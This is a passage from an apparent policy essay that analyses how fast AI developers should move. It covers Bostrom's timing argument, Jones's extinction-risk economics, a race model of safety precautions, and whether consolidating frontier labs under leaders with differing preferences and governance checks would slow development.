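Many critics objected to what Bostrom had left out. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, wishes that a count of life-years leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. If they had, humanity might have died out long ago.

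Bostrom answered that he sees this as one part of a more complicated moral view, not as the right view overall, and wanted to work out what it implies by itself. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and he states that his results don't support any particular policy. But Habryka fairly complained that the paper often omits the qualification, for instance when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy".

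Another commenter calculated how much leaving out future generations matters. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's eight-month wait gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before it takes such a gamble, just as surgeons normally ask a patient before operating. A company without rivals could spend years seeking that agreement, but Bostrom's calculation gives it no reason to.

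Häggström also worried that the paper would encourage AI company leaders, Amodei in particular, to go faster. It did reach Anthropic, whose co-founder Clark (2026) summarised it in February in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. But by September Amodei was asking for a slower pace, so the paper doesn't seem to have had the effect Häggström feared.

### How much risk greater wealth can justify

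Some leaders expect AI to make people much richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for greater wealth. The answer depends on gamma, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and when it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

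Jones starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. If consumption *c* is 1 today and being dead is worth 0, then well-being with a gamma of 2 is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today, rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never exceeds 7, however rich people become.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

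| Gamma | Best length of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, so the useful result is that a small change in the risk or gamma can matter a lot.

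The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, since they have more to lose and less to gain. With a gamma of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, anyone who consumes more than about $63,000 a year should not want to use the AI at all. The heads of AI companies consume far more than that, though they also stand to gain profit and fame.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes only once, at the start. Even if AI immediately made everyone infinitely rich, people with a gamma of 2 should accept a risk of at most 7.1%. Infinite wealth would raise their well-being from 6 to 7, which could justify a risk of one in seven, but ordinary economic growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway. With a gamma of 3, the limit is 2.6%.

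Medical progress raises the acceptable risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with a gamma of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a gamma of 3. So a leader who mainly promises wealth has a much weaker case for taking risks than one who promises cures.

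In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite wealth, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. The second result is compatible with the earlier one that counting future generations favours delay, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Refusing AI forever would deny longer lives to every later generation, while a developer that waits a year denies them almost nothing.

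Jones lists this as a limitation and notes that it might be best to delay AI until safety work has made it less dangerous. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases the original had missed. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people consider extinction worse and would accept less risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

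Spending on safety can also reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the cases he examined, even when he gave no weight to future generations. By comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. A sole developer that spent heavily on safety might need less delay, though some research takes time regardless of funding.

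### Where the leaders disagree

Leaders who all want to save lives can still choose different speeds. They may disagree about how large the risk is, how much a year of delay would reduce it, and whose lives count. In the break-even calculation, changing any one of these beliefs can be enough to change the decision:

| Risk now | Risk after a year | Whose lives count | Fall needed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
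| 0.1% | 0% | People alive now | 0.74 points | Launch |
| 10% | 9.5% | People alive now | 0.66 points | Launch |
| 10% | 8% | People alive now | 0.66 points | Wait |
| 10% | 9.5% | 99 times as many future people too | 0.0066 points | Wait |

LeCun belongs in the first row because he sees no danger that would justify slowing down, and Huang probably belongs there too. At an Axios event in 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI goes really badly at 25%, which includes outcomes less terrible than extinction. If the chance of extinction alone were 25%, a year's delay would have to lower it by only 0.55 percentage points to be justified.

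The founders of Mechanize are closer to the second row, because they don't expect slower development to make the safety problems easier. Amodei expects a year or two of research to reduce the risk greatly, which puts him in the third row. Zuckerberg is harder to place, because he both doubts and accepts the value of extra time in his August essay. The decision depends on how much a year's delay would lower the risk, but none of them seems to have published an estimate.

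The last row applies only if a catastrophe would prevent the future people from existing. A leader who regards intelligent machines as worthy successors, as Verdon may, could expect a vast future population even if AI killed every human. Those future lives would then be the same on both sides of the comparison, so the threshold would return to 0.66 points and the leader would launch.

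## What merging the developers would change if the leader rejects slowing

A leader's beliefs about danger and delay would matter most in a company with no competitors. Many people who worry about racing would still welcome consolidating the many frontier developers into one or a few, because a company that nobody can overtake can take the time to be careful.

Their case is a good one. A sole developer could spend three extra months testing a model without losing ground to a rival that skipped the tests. The best researchers could all work on the same safety problems and share what they found. Nobody would need an antitrust waiver or have to check whether the other side was cheating. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in its 2018 charter, when it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial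 general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did.

Whether a sole developer would use this freedom is up to its leader.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

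A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

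*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With a *µ* of 2 and an *e* of 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. For the same *µ* and *e*, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
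|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has to cut them too. More teams usually raise the risk as well, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. If *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams but only 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a group of five is more likely to include a strong team. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would usually help.

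The formulas need at least two teams, but a single team's choice is easy to work out. It wins at any safety level, so its expected payoff is *s*, and it chooses 1. A merger therefore seems to remove the danger completely.

That result depends on two assumptions: that success is worth the same to the team however long it takes, and that the team estimates the danger correctly. Andreessen would reject the first because he counts the deaths that occur during any delay. LeCun thinks most people who worry about AI misjudge the danger.

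Both objections fit into the model. Suppose complete safety would delay the AI by enough to cost the leader *v*, and he believes in only a fraction *w* of the real danger. With no rivals, his expected payoff is

1 − *w*(1 − *s*) − *vs*

For each unit of *s*, he gains *w* and loses *v*, so he chooses complete safety if *w* is larger than *v* and no safety if it is smaller. This is the break-even calculation for delay in another form. A leader who thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size and puts the loss from delay at 0.2 would take no precautions, and disaster would be certain. In the table, two worried teams that don't know their capabilities avoid disaster altogether, so merging them under this leader would raise the risk of disaster from zero to certainty.

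In practice, precautions come in degrees. The first ones are often easy and effective, so even an unworried leader would take some. But the merger would give him no reason to take the harder ones.

### Preferred pace and race pressure

A developer's speed has two parts, the pace its leader would choose without competitors and the addition from race pressure. Take two invented leaders whose companies both race at 100:

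| | Preferred pace | Added by race pressure | Pace before merger | Pace after merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leader | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Second leader | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 |

An outsider would see no difference between the two leaders today. After a merger, research that now takes a year would take two and a half years under the first leader and about a year and 19 days under the second. Safety researchers would therefore gain 18 months under the first but only about 19 days under the second.

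These figures assume that no rival remains anywhere. If American companies merged and China's did not, some race pressure would continue. For example, if 20 of the first leader's 60 points came from fear of China, his pace would fall only to 60.

A merger also pools computers and researchers. Suppose this raises the fastest possible pace from 100 to 120. The first leader, who wants more time to study each model, could stay at 40 and leave the extra capacity unused. The second leader might want 95% of whatever is possible, and so move at 114, faster than either company went before the merger. Huang's advice to "run as fast as they can" is a preference of this second kind. But large organisations can be slow and short of new ideas, so the merged company might lose some speed whatever its leader wanted.

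Nobody can directly observe a leader's preferred pace while rivals exist. Altman has said that progress should be slower than it could be, which suggests he prefers a pace below 100, but neither he nor anyone else has given a figure.

### Who would be left in charge

If developers that slow down fall behind, the last one left is likely to be one that didn't slow down. Letting one developer win the market would then put a leader who rejects slowing in charge more often than choosing a leader at random would. Likewise, in the race model, when two teams are equally capable, the one with the lower *s* wins.

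Suppose ten developers compete. Five have leaders like the first and already go somewhat slower than their rivals, and five have leaders like the second. If each slower company has a 5% chance of being the survivor and each faster one has a 15% chance, the second kind of leader ends up in charge 75% of the time. Consolidation would remove 32.5 points of speed on average if the survivor were chosen at random, but only about 19 with these odds.

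This selection depends on what leaders do during the race, though, not on what they would prefer. A leader with a preferred pace of 40 who races at 100 until the competition ends is as likely to survive as anyone else. So selection works against leaders who slow down alone but not against those who are only conditionally willing to slow. It also gives a careful leader an excuse to race now so as to be in charge later. Anthropic has long justified building frontier models with a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers that care about safety should be among those at the front. Outsiders can't easily tell a leader who sincerely believes this from one who just wants to go fast.

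Skill can also matter more than haste. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6, and beats a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.5. When each team in the race model knows only its own capability, the most capable team takes the most precautions and still wins. But all the teams in the model have the same values, and it doesn't include one whose leader thinks precautions are pointless.

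Anthropic's success is some evidence that a leader can ask for slower progress without losing. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Amodei had been doing so for six weeks when Reuters reported that the company's share sale would probably value it at $1.5 trillion. This is evidence only about talking about a slowdown, because Anthropic announced its training delay after the sale. The delay was also only six weeks, so it doesn't show how much a year-long one would hurt the company.

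A negotiated merger could have a different result, because someone has to choose who leads the merged company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. If he had accepted, one boardroom decision would have reduced the number of leading developers and put one of the more cautious candidates in charge. Altman returned within days, so a few directors, employees and investors had in effect decided who would lead OpenAI without a contest over who could build AI faster.

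### Who could overrule the leader

A leader's preferred pace matters less if someone else can override it. No one inside Meta can overrule Zuckerberg for long. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), filed in April, he controls 60.8% of the votes. He owns only about 13% of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each. The directors could vote to stop a project or even dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

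Other shareholders have tried to change this. Supporters of a proposal to give every share one vote say 84% of outside shareholders backed it in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page in a database of shareholder resolutions. But all outside shareholders together would have had only 39.2% of the votes in 2026. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* reports that the outside proposals failed at that year's meeting.

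Meta's board defends the arrangement that gives Zuckerberg control because it lets managers concentrate on the long term. That is a fair point here too, since he could order a two-year delay that investors hated and they couldn't remove him for it. His control would make Meta follow his preference whether he wanted to slow down or not.

The board is unlikely to push Zuckerberg towards caution. Marc Andreessen, a director since 2008 whom Meta counts as independent, opposes any deceleration of AI. Unless Meta leaves him out of the safety reviews that Zuckerberg promised in August, he will help decide whether to delay a model.

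Anthropic divides control between its founders and an independent trust. The trust chooses and can remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The seven co-founders choose the other three through a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that share follows the public shareholders' votes if the founders can't reach a majority, and disappears once fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds it.

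So the trust could install a majority that would replace Amodei if he became reckless, and the founders couldn't prevent it just by voting their shares. They have some ways to resist. 凤凰网 reports that a board committee can reject one of the trust's four choices and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, and KSL says that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. In late October, one board seat was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post written before the share sale, identifies it as one of the trust's. That left three directors on each side, and under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties. If that rule still applies, the trust's directors can't outvote the others until the trust fills the seat.

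It's also unclear who has the last word on an individual model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer even to the board on such questions. The trust can change who runs the company, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

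At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes all the company's directors. Altman or someone acting for him normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the foundation's safety committee can halt the release even when the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Since September the committee has included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that when he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

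On paper, this is the clearest power to stop a leader at any of the large American developers. But it covers releases, and a sole developer could keep training a model and using it for research without releasing it. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, so most of the people who would have to overrule the company also help run it. OpenAI's board also had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but most of its members lost their seats when employees and investors revolted. An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of a safety concern, so nobody knows whether a clear safety reason would have won more support.

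DeepSeek has had fewer internal checks. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of it in May 2024, and his own hedge fund financed it. The Chinese state could still overrule him. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A Chinese monopolist could therefore set the pace only as long as Beijing tolerated it.

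In a project run by governments, officials and legislators would take the founder's place, and they can slow a project down against its leader's wishes. In 1970, after American astronauts had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, NASA cancelled its last three planned landings as its budget shrank, although its administrator, Thomas Paine, wanted to go on to Mars. But a government can also want speed. In September 2026 the US government declined Amodei's call to slow down, so an American state project that autumn would have answered to people who had just rejected slowing.

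A merger could remove any of these checks. If Meta bought Anthropic, for example, Zuckerberg would have no obvious reason to keep a trust that could dismiss him.

### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the fullest analysis of consolidation under government influence, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought concluded that a single project would probably be bad on balance, but was very unsure.

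It expected less racing among Western companies, though perhaps not much less, because teams inside one project can still compete and governments might have restrained the separate companies through regulation anyway. Rivalry also has some benefits, since competitors look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

Combining Western computing power might lengthen America's lead over China and leave more time for a pause, but China might respond by combining its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. Forethought also pointed out that a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. The reason given for creating an institution can therefore lead it to favor a fast pace, whoever is in charge.

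Forethought came down against a single project because of the risk of concentrated power. A sole project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Fewer outside experts could discover whether somebody had built secret loyalties into its systems, meaning hidden tendencies to serve particular people. The project would also work closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power and make a coup easier. Rules could require the project to share access, but sharing would then be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

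This conclusion rests on two judgements that others could reasonably reject. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone with a higher estimate would give more weight to reducing competition between developers. They also thought governments could probably regulate several companies well enough, though they listed this as one of the main ways they might be wrong. That worry is more serious given the voluntary promises and unfinished bills in the United States in 2026.

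The case for merging the developers into one project is even weaker if its leader rejects slowing, because the main benefit of merging is less racing. Under the second hypothetical leader, merging lowers speed by 5 points but concentrates power just as much as it would under the first.

The best argument for merging the developers is that a single company is easier to regulate. Inspectors would have one company to visit and one set of data centres to watch, and an order to slow down would put nobody at a disadvantage. Each extra developer is also another chance for something to go wrong. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 23%. A single company would match that risk only if it were more than four times as dangerous as each of the five. In practice, the companies use similar methods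 and share many of the same risks, so the advantage of merging is smaller.

If the government actually controlled the pace, the leader's preference would hardly matter. But officials would need experts to tell whether the company was keeping to the limit, and most of those experts would work for the company. After a merger, there would be no competitor whose engineers could judge whether the company's claims were plausible. The government might also hesitate to interrupt work it depended on.

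Forethought suggested an arrangement that would keep some of this advantage without a monopoly. Several companies would continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model, so one authority would control the pace. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead describes a single project run by several countries and includes a draft treaty. If the member governments had to agree on major decisions, any one leader would have less influence over whether to hurry or wait.

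### What a winner might do

Zuckerberg, LeCun and Verdon would object to the merger as well as to a slowdown, because all three want AI to be widely distributed. If one of them came to control the only frontier developer and acted on that belief, he would release its models' weights or help others compete. The monopoly might not last, and new rivals would bring back the pressure to race.

People often find concentrated power less alarming when they hold it themselves. Zuckerberg argues for a balance of power in the world while keeping most of the votes in his own company. These positions are compatible because Meta has competitors. They would be much harder to reconcile if it had none, and nothing in Meta's rules would force him to choose a balance of power over his own control.

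Predictions about pace are uncertain for a similar reason. A company that opposes limits because it is behind, or supports them because it is ahead, might change its position after winning. Leaders also change their minds for better reasons, as Amodei did between January and September. A company's general attitude toward speed is an even weaker guide. Meta lists "Move Fast" among its values and says "we don't wait until next week to do something we could do today", yet it held Muse back for months.

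A leader's stated reason is a better guide to what he would do, especially if he has already given something up to act on it. But a leader who says that only China stops him from slowing down is predicting his own behavior, and nobody can test that prediction yet.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how such a prediction can fail. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost all the others stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that they had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. By then they had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, and most were close to finishing something they had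 spent years on. AI developers could also find new reasons to continue, such as the cures they expect from AI.

Companies sometimes slow down for reasons other than caution. While competing with Andreessen's Netscape, Microsoft released six major versions of Internet Explorer between 1995 and 2001. Microsoft won, and by 2003 more than nine in ten people online used its browser. The next major version came out in 2006, after a new rival, Firefox, had started taking users. Microsoft's leaders had less need for fast progress, though they had no objection to it. An AI monopolist who loves speed might also spend the money on other things.

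The slower pace didn't make Internet Explorer safe. In 2004, when criminals were exploiting a serious flaw in it, the US government's computer emergency team listed switching to another browser as one possible defence.
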